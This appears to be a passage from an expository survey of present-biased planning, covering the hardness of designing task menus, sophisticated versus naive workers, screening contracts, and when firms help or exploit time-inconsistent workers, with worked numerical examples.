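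Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can efficiently check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November 2026. The hardness results below therefore assume that P and NP differ, meaning that no such algorithm exists.

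Tang et al. and Albers and Kraft independently proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a project has any menu that gets the worker to the goal for a given reward. Albers and Kraft show that the problem is NP-complete for every β strictly between 0 and 1, but it is easy at the two extremes. A worker with β = 1 finishes if the total cost of the cheapest route is no more than the reward, and a worker with β = 0 finishes only along a route on which every task has zero cost. Oren and Soker's problem of finding the most valuable menu is at least as hard, because solving it would also show whether any menu works.

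### Turning a network puzzle into a project

Researchers prove such a result by translating every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. Albers and Kraft start from the problem of deciding whether several pairs of points in a network of one-way links can each be connected by a route, with no two routes sharing a point. This problem is NP-complete when the number of pairs is not fixed.

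Take two pairs, p₁ with q₁ and p₂ with q₂. In Albers and Kraft's construction, scaled to rounder numbers, the worker has β = ½ and a reward of 48, and so quits if the perceived cost exceeds 24. The project has a main route from s through points v₁ to v₅ to the goal, with tasks that cost 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 6, 12 and 24. Two shortcuts leave the main route and run through the network, where every link is free:

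| Shortcut | First task | Entering the network | Leaving the network for the goal | Total after the first task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From v₁ | 6 | 8, at p₁ | 28, at q₁ | 36 |
| From v₂ | 6 | 4, at p₂ | 32, at q₂ | 36 |

A worker who takes a shortcut will later face a task of 28 or 32 and quit, so the menu works only if the worker stays on the main route. But if only the main route is open, the perceived cost at the start is 2.5 + ½ × 47 = 26, and the worker never begins. The principal therefore needs to offer the shortcuts even though the worker must not take them.

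If the network has two separate routes, the principal keeps only those two. At the start, the worker plans to take the first shortcut, at a perceived cost of 2.5 + ½ × 42 = 23.5. At v₁, taking that shortcut has a perceived cost of 6 + ½ × 36 = 24, while going on to the second shortcut again has 23.5, so the worker goes on. At v₂, the second shortcut has a perceived cost of 24 and the main route 23.5, so the worker stays on the main route. From v₃ onward, the perceived cost is always 24, and the worker finishes.

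Now suppose the two routes must meet. If the principal keeps both, a worker who enters at p₂ can cross over and leave at q₁, which costs 4 + 28 = 32 instead of 36. This lowers the perceived cost of the second shortcut at v₂ to 22, so the worker takes it and quits at q₁. If the principal closes the second shortcut, going on from v₁ has a perceived cost of 24.75, so the worker takes the first shortcut and quits there. If the principal closes the first, the perceived cost at the start is 24.75 and the worker never begins.

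A working menu therefore exists exactly when the network puzzle has a solution. The construction extends to any number of pairs, so an efficient method for finding menus would also solve the puzzle efficiently. Finding a menu is hard because unused options can share tasks, so removing an arrow to make one option less tempting can destroy another that the worker needs.

### When the principal already knows the route

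Once the principal has chosen a route, the fees are easy to find with the backward procedure from the previous section. Choosing which options to remove is hard even when the route is known. Oren and Soker proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any menu makes the worker follow a given route, even if every task has one of only two costs. Maximizing the principal's value is therefore also hard. If each task on the given route is worth 1 to the principal and all others are worth 0, the highest possible total equals the number of tasks on the route only if some menu makes the worker follow it.

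They also give an algorithm for the case where every task takes either low or high effort. It is efficient when the route contains only a few low-effort tasks. An unused option helps only if its first task takes more effort than the one the worker does instead, so the worker's task must be low-effort and the option's first task high-effort. A route with k low-effort tasks therefore has at most k places for unused options, and by Kleinberg and Oren's theorem it never needs more than one at each.

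The algorithm still has to choose these options together, since they may share tasks. Oren and Soker give this search a running time proportional to k × n^(4k), where k is the number of low-effort tasks and n is the number of points in the project. For a project with 20 points, the formula gives 160,000 for one low-effort task, 51 billion for two and about 12 quadrillion for three.

### Settling for a menu that is nearly the best

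A principal may not need the best menu. An approximation algorithm runs efficiently and guarantees a result within a stated factor of the best one. Here, the best result is the smallest reward that gets the worker to the goal. Albers and Kraft, and Tang and colleagues, obtained the following limits for a project with n points.

| What the principal can do | Factor an efficient algorithm guarantees | Factor no efficient algorithm can guarantee |
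| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove options | 1 + √n | anything below √n/3 |
| Charge fees | 2 | 1.08192 or less |
| Place rewards along the way and pay for all of them | 2n | exactly the minimum |
| Place rewards along the way and pay only for those collected | none | any factor |

The guarantee for removals comes from leaving a single route open. If β is large, the principal keeps the route with the lowest total cost, which never requires more than 1/β times the smallest possible reward. If β is small, the principal keeps the route whose hardest task is as easy as possible, where c is the cost of that task. Every menu makes the worker do some task that costs at least c, so the reward must be at least c/β. The chosen route has fewer than n tasks, none costing more than c, so a reward of c/β + nc is enough, which is at most 1 + βn times the minimum. Switching between the two rules at β = 1/√n gives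 the factor of 1 + √n.

For a project with 900 points, the algorithm guarantees a reward within a factor of 31 of the smallest that works, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor much less than 10. The proof of this limit uses a β of about 1/√n, or 0.03 in this case, which means the worker counts an effort of 100 tomorrow as 3. But for a worker with β = ½, keeping only the route with the least total effort never requires more than twice the smallest reward, however large the project is.

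Fomin and Strømme improved on this with an algorithm that finds the best single route in time proportional to the size of the project. It works backward from the goal, recording at each point the least total cost of a remaining route on which the worker would never quit. Lowering the total cost of the later steps can only make the worker more willing to take the earlier ones, so the algorithm never has to revise a choice.

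In the five-task project, no single route worked for a reward of 12, but the algorithm finds that the route through c works for 13. The principal pays about 8 percent more than with the best menu but doesn't have to search for it. However, a single route can replace the best menu only if the principal, unlike the doctoral advisor, does not care which tasks the worker does.

Albers and Kraft's 2017 algorithm for setting fees first finds the route on which the highest perceived cost is lowest. In the certificate example, this is the route through the 100 lessons, where the perceived cost never exceeds 5.4, so no set of fees can work with a reward below 10.8. The algorithm then sets fees for which a reward of twice this lower bound is always enough. It would charge 10 for registering, and the worker would need a reward of 20.8. If the principal instead charged the smallest fees that keep the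 worker on the same route, a reward slightly above 11.6 would be enough.

A guarantee of 2 improves on the cheapest single route only if β is below ½, because that route is within a factor of 1/β of even the best fees. The hardness limit also depends on the bias. The proof rules out a guarantee of 1 + β(1 − β)⁴, which is largest at β = 1/5, where it equals 1.08192, and is only about 1.03 at β = ½.

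The problem is hardest when the principal places rewards along the way. If the principal must pay for every reward on offer, Tang and colleagues show that finding the smallest total is NP-hard, but they give an algorithm whose total is at most 2n times the smallest, or 40 times for 20 points. If the principal pays only for the rewards the worker collects, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP. The smallest payment may be zero, as when Alice's family got the car washed for nothing, and an algorithm guaranteed to stay within even a million times the smallest payment would have to find a free scheme whenever one exists. Albers and Kraft prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Free schemes are hard to find because a reward that lures the worker at one stage may be worth collecting from a later one, so the principal has to choose rewards that do not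 conflict.

### Projects with a simple structure

A problem that is hard in general can be manageable when some feature of it, such as the number of removals, is small. An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is a fixed power of the project's size multiplied by a factor, possibly large, that depends only on that feature. Oren and Soker's algorithm is not fixed-parameter tractable because the number of low-effort tasks appears in the exponent of n.

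Fomin and Strømme study how the difficulty depends on the number of branch points, where the menu gives the worker more than one way to continue. A menu with no branch points is a single route, which is easy to find. Allowing just one branch point makes the problem NP-complete. As with choosing which shortcuts to add, the problem is hard because the unused option may need to have one exact total cost.

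Their proof relies on projects with enormous costs. If all costs are whole numbers and their sum W is moderate, only a limited number of totals can occur, and an algorithm can keep track of them all. Fomin and Strømme's algorithm runs in time (n × W)^(O(k)) for k branch points, where O(k) stands for at most a constant times k. In the doctorate example, W is 29. The method suits menus with one or two branch points, such as the one for the five-day course, because k is again in the exponent. Fomin and Strømme show that this is probably unavoidable.

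A principal may also be limited to a few changes. Belova and colleagues (2024) ask whether removing at most k arrows can get the worker to complete a set of required tasks and reach the goal. With 100 arrows, trying every possibility means checking about 167,000 menus for up to three removals and more than a billion for up to six. They prove that the exponent in any algorithm's running time almost certainly has to grow with k, even if there is only one required task.

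This result holds even when β = 1, so the hardness does not come from present bias. A principal who can remove any number of arrows can steer a time-consistent worker by leaving only one route open. With a limited number of removals, the principal has to find the few arrows whose loss makes every competing route too long, which is already hard. The problem also remains NP-hard when all arrows but one cost 1, so the hardness does not depend on huge costs.

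Limiting the length of the project does help. Belova and colleagues give a fixed-parameter algorithm for projects in which no route has more than m tasks and the principal removes at most k arrows. If the worker goes wrong on the current menu, the principal must remove at least one arrow from the plans the worker made along the way, or the worker will make the same plans and go wrong again. With m = 5, these plans contain at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 arrows, so the principal tries removing each of them in turn and repeats the process. With three removals, the principal checks at most 15³ = 3,375 final menus, whether the project has 100 arrows or 10,000.

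The problem is also manageable if routes seldom part and rejoin. We can measure this by the smallest number of arrows whose removal leaves no loops, ignoring the arrows' directions. For the doctorate, this number is 2. Belova and colleagues show how to efficiently shrink any project to an equivalent one whose size depends only on this number.

In 2026, Belova and colleagues allowed the principal to both remove and add arrows, as the team lead does with the engineer, and looked for the fewest changes. Their main algorithm is fast if the project is tree-like and its routes have few distinct costs. A project is tree-like if removing a few points at a time splits it into separate parts. The standard measure of this is treewidth, which is 2 for the doctorate. The worker's choice at a point depends on later tasks only through the least total cost from each next point, so an algorithm can treat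 the parts separately and track only those totals at the points where parts meet.

The running time is L raised to a multiple of the treewidth, times a fixed power of the number of arrows, where L is the number of distinct costs among all routes to the goal, from every starting point. In the doctorate example, L is 10, counting the cost of 0 at the goal. If a company measures every task in whole days and no route takes more than 100 days, L is at most 101, no matter how many tasks there are.

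Both conditions matter. The problem is NP-hard even at treewidth 2, where the hard cases must have a very large number of distinct costs. Having few points does not make the problem easy either, because many alternative tasks may connect the same two points.

### Finding a menu in practice

A principal with a small project can ignore most of these results and check every menu. A project with 25 arrows has about 34 million menus, which a computer can check in 34 seconds at a million per second. Kleinberg and Oren's theorem on minimal menus shortens the search further, because the principal can skip every menu that has more than two arrows leaving the same point.

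For larger projects, NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm handles every case, but the cases in the proofs are unusual. In the network construction, whether the worker finishes depends on whether the shortcuts total 32 or 36. Belova and colleagues, who have autonomous software agents in mind as well as people, argue that real projects, such as curricula and staged workflows, tend to be layered, short and close to tree-like. This is plausible, but they support it mainly with general reasoning about how people organize work and do not measure the projects that teachers or managers design.

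Real estimates of effort are also too rough to support fine distinctions. A principal can round them to whole or half days, which reduces the number of distinct totals and speeds up the search. But a menu found this way may be right at the worker's limit. In the doctorate, the perceived cost at the start is exactly 8, and the student would not begin if the first project took 6.1 units of effort instead of 6. A reward slightly above the computed minimum protects against such errors and costs less than a more precise search.

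All of these algorithms also need the worker's β as an input. With a reward of 24, removing d–e gets the student to do the advisor's project only if β is at least ⅓ and below ½. A student with a lower β never starts, and one with a higher β earns the degree through b and c.

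## What if the worker foresees the bias, or the principal cannot measure it?

Most algorithms for finding menus assume a naive worker with a known β. But some workers know about their bias and plan around it, and a principal can rarely measure it reliably.

### The doctorate, worked backward

A sophisticated doctoral student with β = ⅓ predicts each later choice before making an earlier one. At d, the student would take the detour through e, as the naive student does, so reaching d means 3 + 7 = 10 more units of effort. At a, the perceived cost is therefore 1 + 10/3 = 4⅓ for going to d and 3⅓ for going through b and c. The student expects to go through b and c, perceives a cost of exactly 8 at the start, and earns the degree with 12 units of effort. The naive student needs 17 on the same menu.

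If the advisor removes the detour d–e to get d–t done, going from a to d has a perceived cost of 1 + 6/3 = 3, so this student foresees going there. The perceived cost at the start is then 6 + 7/3 = 8⅓, and the student never begins. The route through b and c is still open, but the student knows they would not keep to it.

A partially naive student has the same β but predicts later choices using β̂ instead. With d–e removed, this student expects to go to d if 1 + 6β̂ is less than 2 + 4β̂, which happens when β̂ is below ½. The menu therefore works only on students whose β̂ is above ½. These students may know that they are biased, as long as they underestimate the bias enough.

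| Believed bias (β̂) | All projects open | d–e removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⅓ to 3/7 | Graduates through b and c, effort 12 | Never starts |
| 3/7 to ½ | Never starts | Never starts |
| Above ½ | Graduates through d and e, effort 17 | Graduates through d–t, effort 13 |

Students in the middle row do not start even when every project is open. They foresee leaving the route through b and c, but they expect to do d–t afterward, so they perceive a cost of 8⅓. If they had also foreseen the detour, d would have looked worse and they would have expected to stay on the route through b and c.

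An unused option cannot get the sophisticated student to do d–t, because the route's perceived cost at the start is 8⅓ whatever other options are available. The advisor can instead raise the reward to 25 or split the first project into steps of 2.4 and 3.6. Splitting lowers the perceived cost at the start to 2.4 + (3.6 + 7)/3 = 5.93, and it does not depend on the student wrongly predicting their own behavior, as an unused option does.

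### How much effort foresight saves

In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove that a sophisticated worker who has to finish never spends more than 1/β times the minimum effort, however large the project. In the job whose required effort grows by half each day, a naive worker with β = ½ who can postpone it twenty times spends more than 3,300 times the minimum. A sophisticated worker with the same β does the job on the first or second day, with 1 or 1.5 times the minimum effort.

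The proof works backward from the goal. At each point, the worker correctly forecasts the effort that will follow each available step, and leaves the route with the least total effort only for a step whose perceived effort is no higher. If the worker would spend at most 1/β times the minimum effort from every later point, the same limit therefore holds from the current point.

Foresight does not always help, though. Suppose a worker with β = ½ can do a job today with 10 units of effort, which leaves a finishing touch that takes 1 unit tomorrow or 1.8 the day after. The worker can also postpone the whole job, which will then take 21.6 units. A naive worker expects to finish tomorrow, compares 10 + ½ × 1 = 10.5 with ½ × 21.6 = 10.8, and does the job today. The next day they put off the finishing touch, because ½ × 1.8 = 0.9 is less than 1, and so spend 11.8 units in total. A sophisticated worker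 foresees this delay, compares 10 + ½ × 1.8 = 10.9 with 10.8, and postpones the whole job, which takes 21.6 units.

### A larger reward can drive the worker away

A sophisticated worker never quits partway, because they do not start a project they expect to abandon. But Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan found that raising the reward can make such a worker decline the project. In their example, a worker with β = ½ starts with a task that takes 3 units of effort. The worker can then finish at once with 3 more units, or wait without effort and finish later with 5.

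With a reward of 9, the worker quits if the perceived cost exceeds 4.5, half the reward. Finishing later would cost 5, which is too much, so waiting is not a real option. The worker expects to finish at once, perceives a cost of 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 at the start, and does the project. With a reward of 10, the limit rises to 5, so finishing later becomes just acceptable. After the first task the worker would then wait, since ½ × 5 = 2.5 is less than 3. Foreseeing this, they perceive a cost of 3 + ½ × 5 = 5.5 at the start and decline. With a reward of 11, the limit is 5.5, so they accept and finish late.

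The principal can avoid the problem by removing the option to finish late. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove that any menu that gets a sophisticated worker to finish the project contains a single route that would do so on its own for the same reward. A principal who only wants the project finished can therefore find the cheapest menu quickly, whereas finding it for naive workers is NP-hard.

Placing rewards along the way never does better than removing options, and in some projects it costs nearly twice as much. A sophisticated Alice would also turn down her family's offer of 10 euros for washing the car and cleaning her room, since she would know she would stop after washing the car and get nothing.

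### Workers who misjudge their own bias

The guarantee of 1/β fails as soon as the worker is slightly too optimistic. Suppose the cost of a job grows by 90 percent a day and the worker has β = 0.5 but believes it is β̂ = 0.55. Each day, the worker weighs the cost of doing the job tomorrow at 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 times the cost of doing it now, so they wait. They expect to do the job the next day, because with β̂ = 0.55 they would weigh the cost of waiting again at 1.045 times the cost of doing it then. After ten days the job costs more than 600 times as much as it did at the start.

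Workers who overestimate their bias do much better. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan show that such workers expend at most 1/β̂ times the minimum effort, so someone with β = 0.5 who believes it is 0.45 expends at most 2.2 times the minimum. However, they cite evidence suggesting that most people underestimate their bias. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people who misjudge their bias often choose the wrong commitment contract.

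Experience could correct such mistakes. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) considers a naive person who faces the same problem repeatedly and each time expects to act as they did the time before. For the four-week report, two repetitions are enough for the worker to act like a sophisticated one. After the first repetition, the worker expects to keep waiting until the fourth Saturday, so they write on the first Saturday and lose 3. After the second repetition, they expect to write on the second Saturday if they wait, so they wait and lose 5.

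This assumes that workers learn what they would have done on every Saturday. A worker who writes the report on the first Saturday never finds out what they would have done on the second. Real projects also rarely repeat exactly, so workers probably learn much more slowly.

### Letting workers sort themselves

A principal who cannot tell how naive each worker is can offer several contracts and let the workers choose, which economists call screening. Suppose the doctoral advisor opens two programs. One has every project and a reward of 24, and the other leaves out d–e and has a reward of 24.5. A naive student expects to go through b and c in either program, takes the second for the extra 0.5, and ends up doing d–t. A sophisticated student sees that the second program's perceived cost of 8⅓ exceeds its perceived reward of 8.17, and takes the first.

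Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, study this kind of sorting by a monopolist. Customers sign a contract in one period and choose an action, such as how much to gamble, in the next. The seller knows that their tastes will have changed by then, but each customer puts some probability θ on their tastes staying the same, so θ = 0 means sophisticated and θ = 1 means naive. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, by contrast, partially naive people are certain of a wrong value, β̂, for their future present bias.

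In one example, a casino guest wants to play a slot machine once and will pay up to $6 for it. After playing once, the guest will pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers games at $6 each, or a free first game with the option of ten more for $49.99. A sophisticated guest buys one game for $6, knowing they won't want another at that price. A naive guest takes the free game, expecting to stop there, and then buys the other ten.

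Eliaz and Spiegler also work through a credit card example in which a customer can be anywhere between the two extremes. In round numbers, a customer values 50 units of credit at 50 and 100 units at 75 when signing, but will value 100 units at 100 when the time comes to spend. Lending costs the company 0.6 per unit. With θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company's best pair of contracts is:

| Price of 50 units | Price of 100 units | Who signs |
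| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Prohibitive | Customers with θ below 0.6 |
| 40 | 90 | Customers with θ above 0.6 |

The second contract is a bet between the company and the customer. The customer gains 10 if they stop at 50 units and loses 15, judged in advance, if they use all 100. At θ = 0.6, the expected gain equals the expected loss. When the time comes, the customer gets the same surplus of 10 from 50 units for 40 as from 100 units for 90, so the company can get them to use all 100. If the company discounted the first 50 units further, it would have to cut the price of 100 by the same amount to keep the customer from stopping at 50, which limits how much it can win.

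In general, Eliaz and Spiegler find that customers below some level of naivety all choose the same contract, which commits them to the action they want in advance, while more naive customers take bets. Profits rise with the customer's naivety. The seller excludes nobody, because the commitment contract leaves every customer with zero gain, so naive customers gain nothing by choosing it. An ordinary monopolist, by contrast, may refuse to serve people with a low willingness to pay so that others cannot copy them and pay less.

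The model works only if customers do not ask why a casino would give away a game. Eliaz and Spiegler defend this by assuming that customers either do not realize the seller knows more than they do, or think its knowledge applies only to other people.

### Sorting people who also need flexibility

Screening is harder if workers know their bias but differ in its strength, and if the best action depends on circumstances that only they observe. Galperti (2015), in *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, studies a planner or a monopolist who supplies commitment devices to such people. If the supplier can observe each person's inconsistency, everyone gets a device with the efficient amount of flexibility. Otherwise, people with little bias may want the device meant for people with a strong bias.

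For example, suppose a task brings a benefit of 14 later and costs 4, 12 or 20 today, with equal probability. It is worth doing at 4 or 12, but a person with β = ½ values the benefit at 7 on the day and does the task only at 4. A device that pays a later bonus of 10 for doing the task raises this value to 12, so they also do it at 12. They collect 6⅔ in bonuses on average and gain another ⅔ from doing the task at 12, so they will pay up to 7⅓ for the device. A time-consistent person does not need the device, but with it they would do the task even at 20 and collect 10 every time. At a price of 7⅓, they would be ⅔ better off than without it, and the supplier would lose 2⅔.

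Galperti finds that the monopolist, and possibly the planner, responds by cutting flexibility at both ends of the efficient range in the device for the more inconsistent person, which discourages the less inconsistent person from choosing it. *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the supplier may have to put unused options into the device for the less inconsistent person. These options probably help because they tempt only people with a strong bias, who foresee giving in and so avoid that device.

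Unused options can also separate real needs from temptation. Amador and colleagues had found that a saver's principal usually has to give up some flexibility to get commitment. Bond and Sigurdsson (2018), in *Commitment Contracts*, ask when a contract can provide both, delivering exactly the plan the saver wanted in advance. Their main condition is that people who need to spend a lot today benefit less from extra money later.

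For example, a saver with β = ½ knows that a repair bill will come either this month or next. Withdrawing savings now is worth 12 if the bill has come and 8 if it has not, and it costs 10 in the distant future. In advance, the saver wants to withdraw only if the bill has come. When the time comes, the 10 counts as only 5, so they withdraw either way.

Suppose that anyone who withdraws this month may take a loan next month that costs 16 in the distant future. The loan is worth 9 to someone who still faces the bill and 3 to someone who has paid it. Next month the 16 will count as 8, so only a saver who still faces the bill would borrow. A sophisticated saver without a bill this month foresees this, values withdrawing at 8 + ½ × (9 − 10 − 16) = −0.5, and leaves the money alone. A saver with a bill this month withdraws and later does not take the loan.

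Nobody takes the loan, but offering it gives the saver both commitment and flexibility. If an urgent need today usually lasted into next month, the loan would also tempt savers with real needs. The contract is also dangerous for naive savers. Those without a bill would withdraw, expecting to refuse the loan, but then take it and end up 9 worse off in total.

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study firms that offer contracts to naive consumers. The welfare loss from present bias vanishes as the contracts get longer, even if the firms do not know how naive each consumer is, but not if they do not know how present-biased each consumer is (β). In that case, as Gottlieb and Zhang explain in a 2020 version, firms offer contracts with too little saving to everyone but the most time-consistent consumers.

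### One set of fees for every worker

A principal may prefer a single scheme that works for every likely β. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob have two weeks to train for a race. An easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week. A hard one takes 3 units in the first week and 9 in the second. The race takes 13 units after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones and 16 after one of each. The reward is 27. Alice has β = 0.49 and Bob has β = 0.51.

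Alice's perceived effort is 1 + 0.49 × 14 = 7.86 for easy workouts and 3 + 0.49 × 10 = 7.90 for hard ones, so she chooses the easy ones, sticks to them and finishes. Bob's figures are 8.14 and 8.10, so he starts with a hard workout. In the second week, his perceived effort is 9.51 for another hard workout and 9.16 for an easy one, so he switches. The race then takes an effort of 16, but he values the reward at only 13.77, so he quits. Bob fails although he is less biased than Alice. A principal therefore cannot set the fees for the most biased worker and assume that the same fees will work for everyone else.

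A fee of 0.5 for switching from hard to easy workouts solves the problem here. It raises the perceived cost of switching to 9.66, so Bob stays with the hard workouts and finishes. The fee never applies to Alice.

Albers and Kraft ask how much more reward a principal needs if the fees have to suit a whole set of β values. They prove that the smallest reward that works for the whole set is at most twice the largest reward needed for any single β in it. In some projects the ratio comes close to 1.1.

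The proof starts from the route that the most biased worker would follow for the smallest reward. Any less biased worker will also finish this route for that reward, as long as they stay on it. The principal then blocks every way off the route except the paths to the goal that take the least effort, and charges a fee for entering each of these paths. The fee equals the effort of the path's hardest task before it rejoins the route, so a worker who leaves the route meets no task that takes more effort than the fee they have already accepted. The fees add at most as much as the effort of the remaining work, so doubling the reward is enough.

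This argument fails if β changes during the project, because a worker may enter a detour when β is high and reach its hardest task when β is low. Albers and Kraft's fees then have to be higher, and the reward may have to be up to 1 + τ times as large, where τ is the highest possible β divided by the lowest. If β can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, this factor is 3. In some projects the principal cannot get the factor below about τ/2, and an efficient algorithm with a fixed guarantee is unlikely to exist.

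The problem becomes easy if the worker is sometimes completely unbiased, because such a worker may take the least-effort route from any point. The principal then only has to find a set of points from which even the most biased worker would continue along a route inside the set, and charge a prohibitive fee for leaving it.

### A bias that changes from day to day

Albers and Kraft guard against every possible sequence of β, whereas Gravin and three co-authors draw β at random each day and calculate the expected effort. In their model, even a worker who is often unbiased can waste a lot of effort. Suppose β is 1 on average one day in three and ⅓ on the others, and the effort homework takes doubles each day as the student forgets the lecture. The student does it on the first unbiased day, after an average delay of about two days. But the rare long delays add so much effort that the expected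 effort is about 26 times the minimum if the deadline is day 10, and about 470 times if it is day 20.

If a day's delay multiplies the cost of finishing by x, the worker waits when 1/β is above x, so each day the expected cost is multiplied by x times the probability of waiting. Let z be the largest value of this product over all x. If z is below 1, the expected effort is at most 1/(1 − z) times the minimum, however long the project. If z is above 1, the expected effort can grow exponentially with the project's length. For a worker who has β = ½ on some days and no bias on the others, z is twice the share of biased days. With 40 percent biased days, z is 0.8 and the expected effort is at most five times the minimum. With 60 percent, z is 1.2 and the expected effort can grow by a fifth each day.

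The wasted effort depends on the project as well as the worker. Total effort over n days is at most n times the minimum, whatever the distribution of the bias, if delay never leaves the worker further from the goal than at the start. A runner who skips training, for example, falls back at worst to their original fitness. If no choice ever sets the worker back, occasional unbiased days are enough to keep the waste small.

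Suppose skis cost 300 to buy or 30 a weekend to rent, and the season lasts 40 weekends. A skier with a constant β of ⅓ always rents and spends 1,200. A skier who is unbiased on one weekend in three buys after about two rentals and spends about 360 on average. A principal who can't predict a worker's unbiased days can still help by making sure a day's delay does not undo earlier work or make the rest harder.

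## When does the menu help the worker, and when does it exploit the worker?

An unused option left the doctoral student better off and Alice worse off. The effect depends on what the worker gives up for a plan they later drop, and people choosing between jobs may give up a better job.

### A career track that nobody takes

Suppose a firm offers new employees two career tracks. Track A takes 10 units of effort and later pays 18, while track B takes 4 and later pays 10. Another employer offers a job that also takes 4 and later pays 11. The worker is naive with β = ½ and must turn down the other job to join the firm.

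| | Gain, judged in advance | Value when the work is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track A | 18 − 10 = 8 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Track B | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Other job | 11 − 4 = 7 | 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 |

The worker joins because track A looks better than the other job. When the work is due, they choose track B and end up with 6 instead of 7. Without track A, the firm would have to pay 11 for the same work.

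Englmaier and colleagues call track A the virtual contract and track B the real one. The firm could also pay less than in this example. Once the other job is gone, the worker will do track B for anything above 8, so the firm could cut the pay almost to 8, leaving the worker with little more than 4.

The firm can exploit only some workers with this offer. A worker with β above ¾ would take track A, and the firm would have to pay 18. A sophisticated worker with a lower β would foresee choosing track B and take the other job. A partially naive worker with a lower β would accept the offer expecting to choose track A, then choose track B, if their believed bias, β̂, is above ¾.

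### What the worker gives up

The same two tracks can also help a worker. Suppose there is no other job, but joining the firm requires training that takes 3.5 units of effort on the day of signing. If the firm offers only track B, the worker compares 3.5 with ½ × 6 = 3 and declines, although the job would bring a gain of 2.5. If the firm also offers track A, the worker compares 3.5 with ½ × 8 = 4 and joins, then later chooses track B and gains 2.5.

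| What the firm offers | Worker's gain with the other job available | Worker's gain with training and no other job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track A, and track B for 10 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Only track B, for 10 | 7 (takes the other job) | 0 (declines) |
| Only track B, for 11 | 7 | 3.5 |

When nothing is due on the day of signing, present bias does not distort the choice between jobs, because β scales both down equally. The worker's only mistake is about which track they will take, so track A can change the decision only by getting them to accept less than they give up. When joining takes immediate effort, present bias makes the worker undervalue the job, and their mistaken plan to take track A offsets this. The doctoral student gained in this way, because the first project took 6 units of effort right away. Alice also had to make an effort at the start, but her family had attached all the pay to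 the part she would drop.

Even the worker who needs training would be better off if the firm paid 11 for track B, so whether track A helps this worker depends on what the firm would do without it. If the work is worth only 10.50 to the firm, the firm would not hire the worker without track A.

Employers can also help workers by restricting them, and this doesn't depend on workers making a mistaken plan. Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) compares firms to classrooms and describes bosses as getting people to work hard and then rewarding them. Laibson adds that institutions rarely advertise these rules as help with self-control.

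### A promotion that is always a year away

In the two-track example, the worker is stuck because the other job is gone. Englmaier and colleagues show that a firm can keep naive workers below what they could earn elsewhere even if the workers can leave every year.

Suppose the work takes 4 units of effort a year and produces 15 for the firm, and the other job is always available with its gain of 7. The firm and the worker both discount each further year by δ = 0.8, and the worker also has β = ½. The firm offers two contracts:

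- On the ordinary track, the worker earns 7.8 a year and gains 3.8.
- On the fast track, the worker first goes through a probation year that leaves them with −1, for example because they earn only 3. From then on they earn 15 a year and gain 11.

Each year on the ordinary track leaves the worker 3.2 worse off than the other job would. The worker accepts this because they plan to start the fast track next year. Compared with the other job, the probation year leaves them 8 worse off and each later year leaves them 4 better off. Discounted to the probation year, the later gains are worth 16, so the plan is worth 16 − 8 = 8 next year. Today it is worth ½ × 0.8 × 8 = 3.2, which just makes up for this year's loss.

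When next year comes, the worker weighs the full burden of the probation year, 8, against later gains that count as only ½ × 16 = 8. If the firm makes probation slightly harder, the worker puts it off for another year. This happens every year, so the firm keeps paying 7.8 for work that would otherwise cost it 11.

With the best contract for the firm, the worker's yearly loss is

β(1 − β) × δ²/(1 − δ) × S,

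where S is the yearly surplus from the job, here 15 − 11 = 4. The loss is largest at β = ½. At β = 0.9 or β = 0.1 it falls from 3.2 to about 1.2, because a worker with little bias mostly does what they plan, and a worker with a very strong bias cares little about promises. Ordinary patience makes the loss larger, since a patient worker gives up more today for the fast track.

The loss shrinks toward the end of a career because the firm has fewer good years left to promise. In the example, it is about 2.8 with ten years to come, 1.9 with five and 0.6 with two, and there is none in the last two years. Englmaier and colleagues note that this pattern roughly fits labor markets in which older workers earn more relative to what they produce.

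A worker with some bargaining power loses less, but the loss disappears only if they have all the bargaining power. Learning helps only if the worker comes to foresee their bias exactly, because any worker with β̂ above β still expects to start the fast track. A sophisticated worker loses nothing, since the firm can pay them for each year's effort within that year.

The model assumes that the firm can bind itself to a promise for decades and that the worker still believes, after many postponements, that next year will be different. Fahn and Seibel (2019), in *Inconsistent time preferences and on-the-job search*, find that when firms cannot offer long-term contracts, naive workers can do better than sophisticated or time-consistent workers, and that they search more for other jobs.

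### Whose preferences count

Whether a worker loses depends on which preferences we use to judge. Most economists use the preferences the worker has in advance, which amounts to setting β = 1. By this standard, track A is worth 8 and track B is worth 6. Gottlieb and Zhang give the usual reason for this choice, which is that a person with β-δ preferences gives extra weight to a moment only while living in it, and disapproves of that extra weight at every other time in life.

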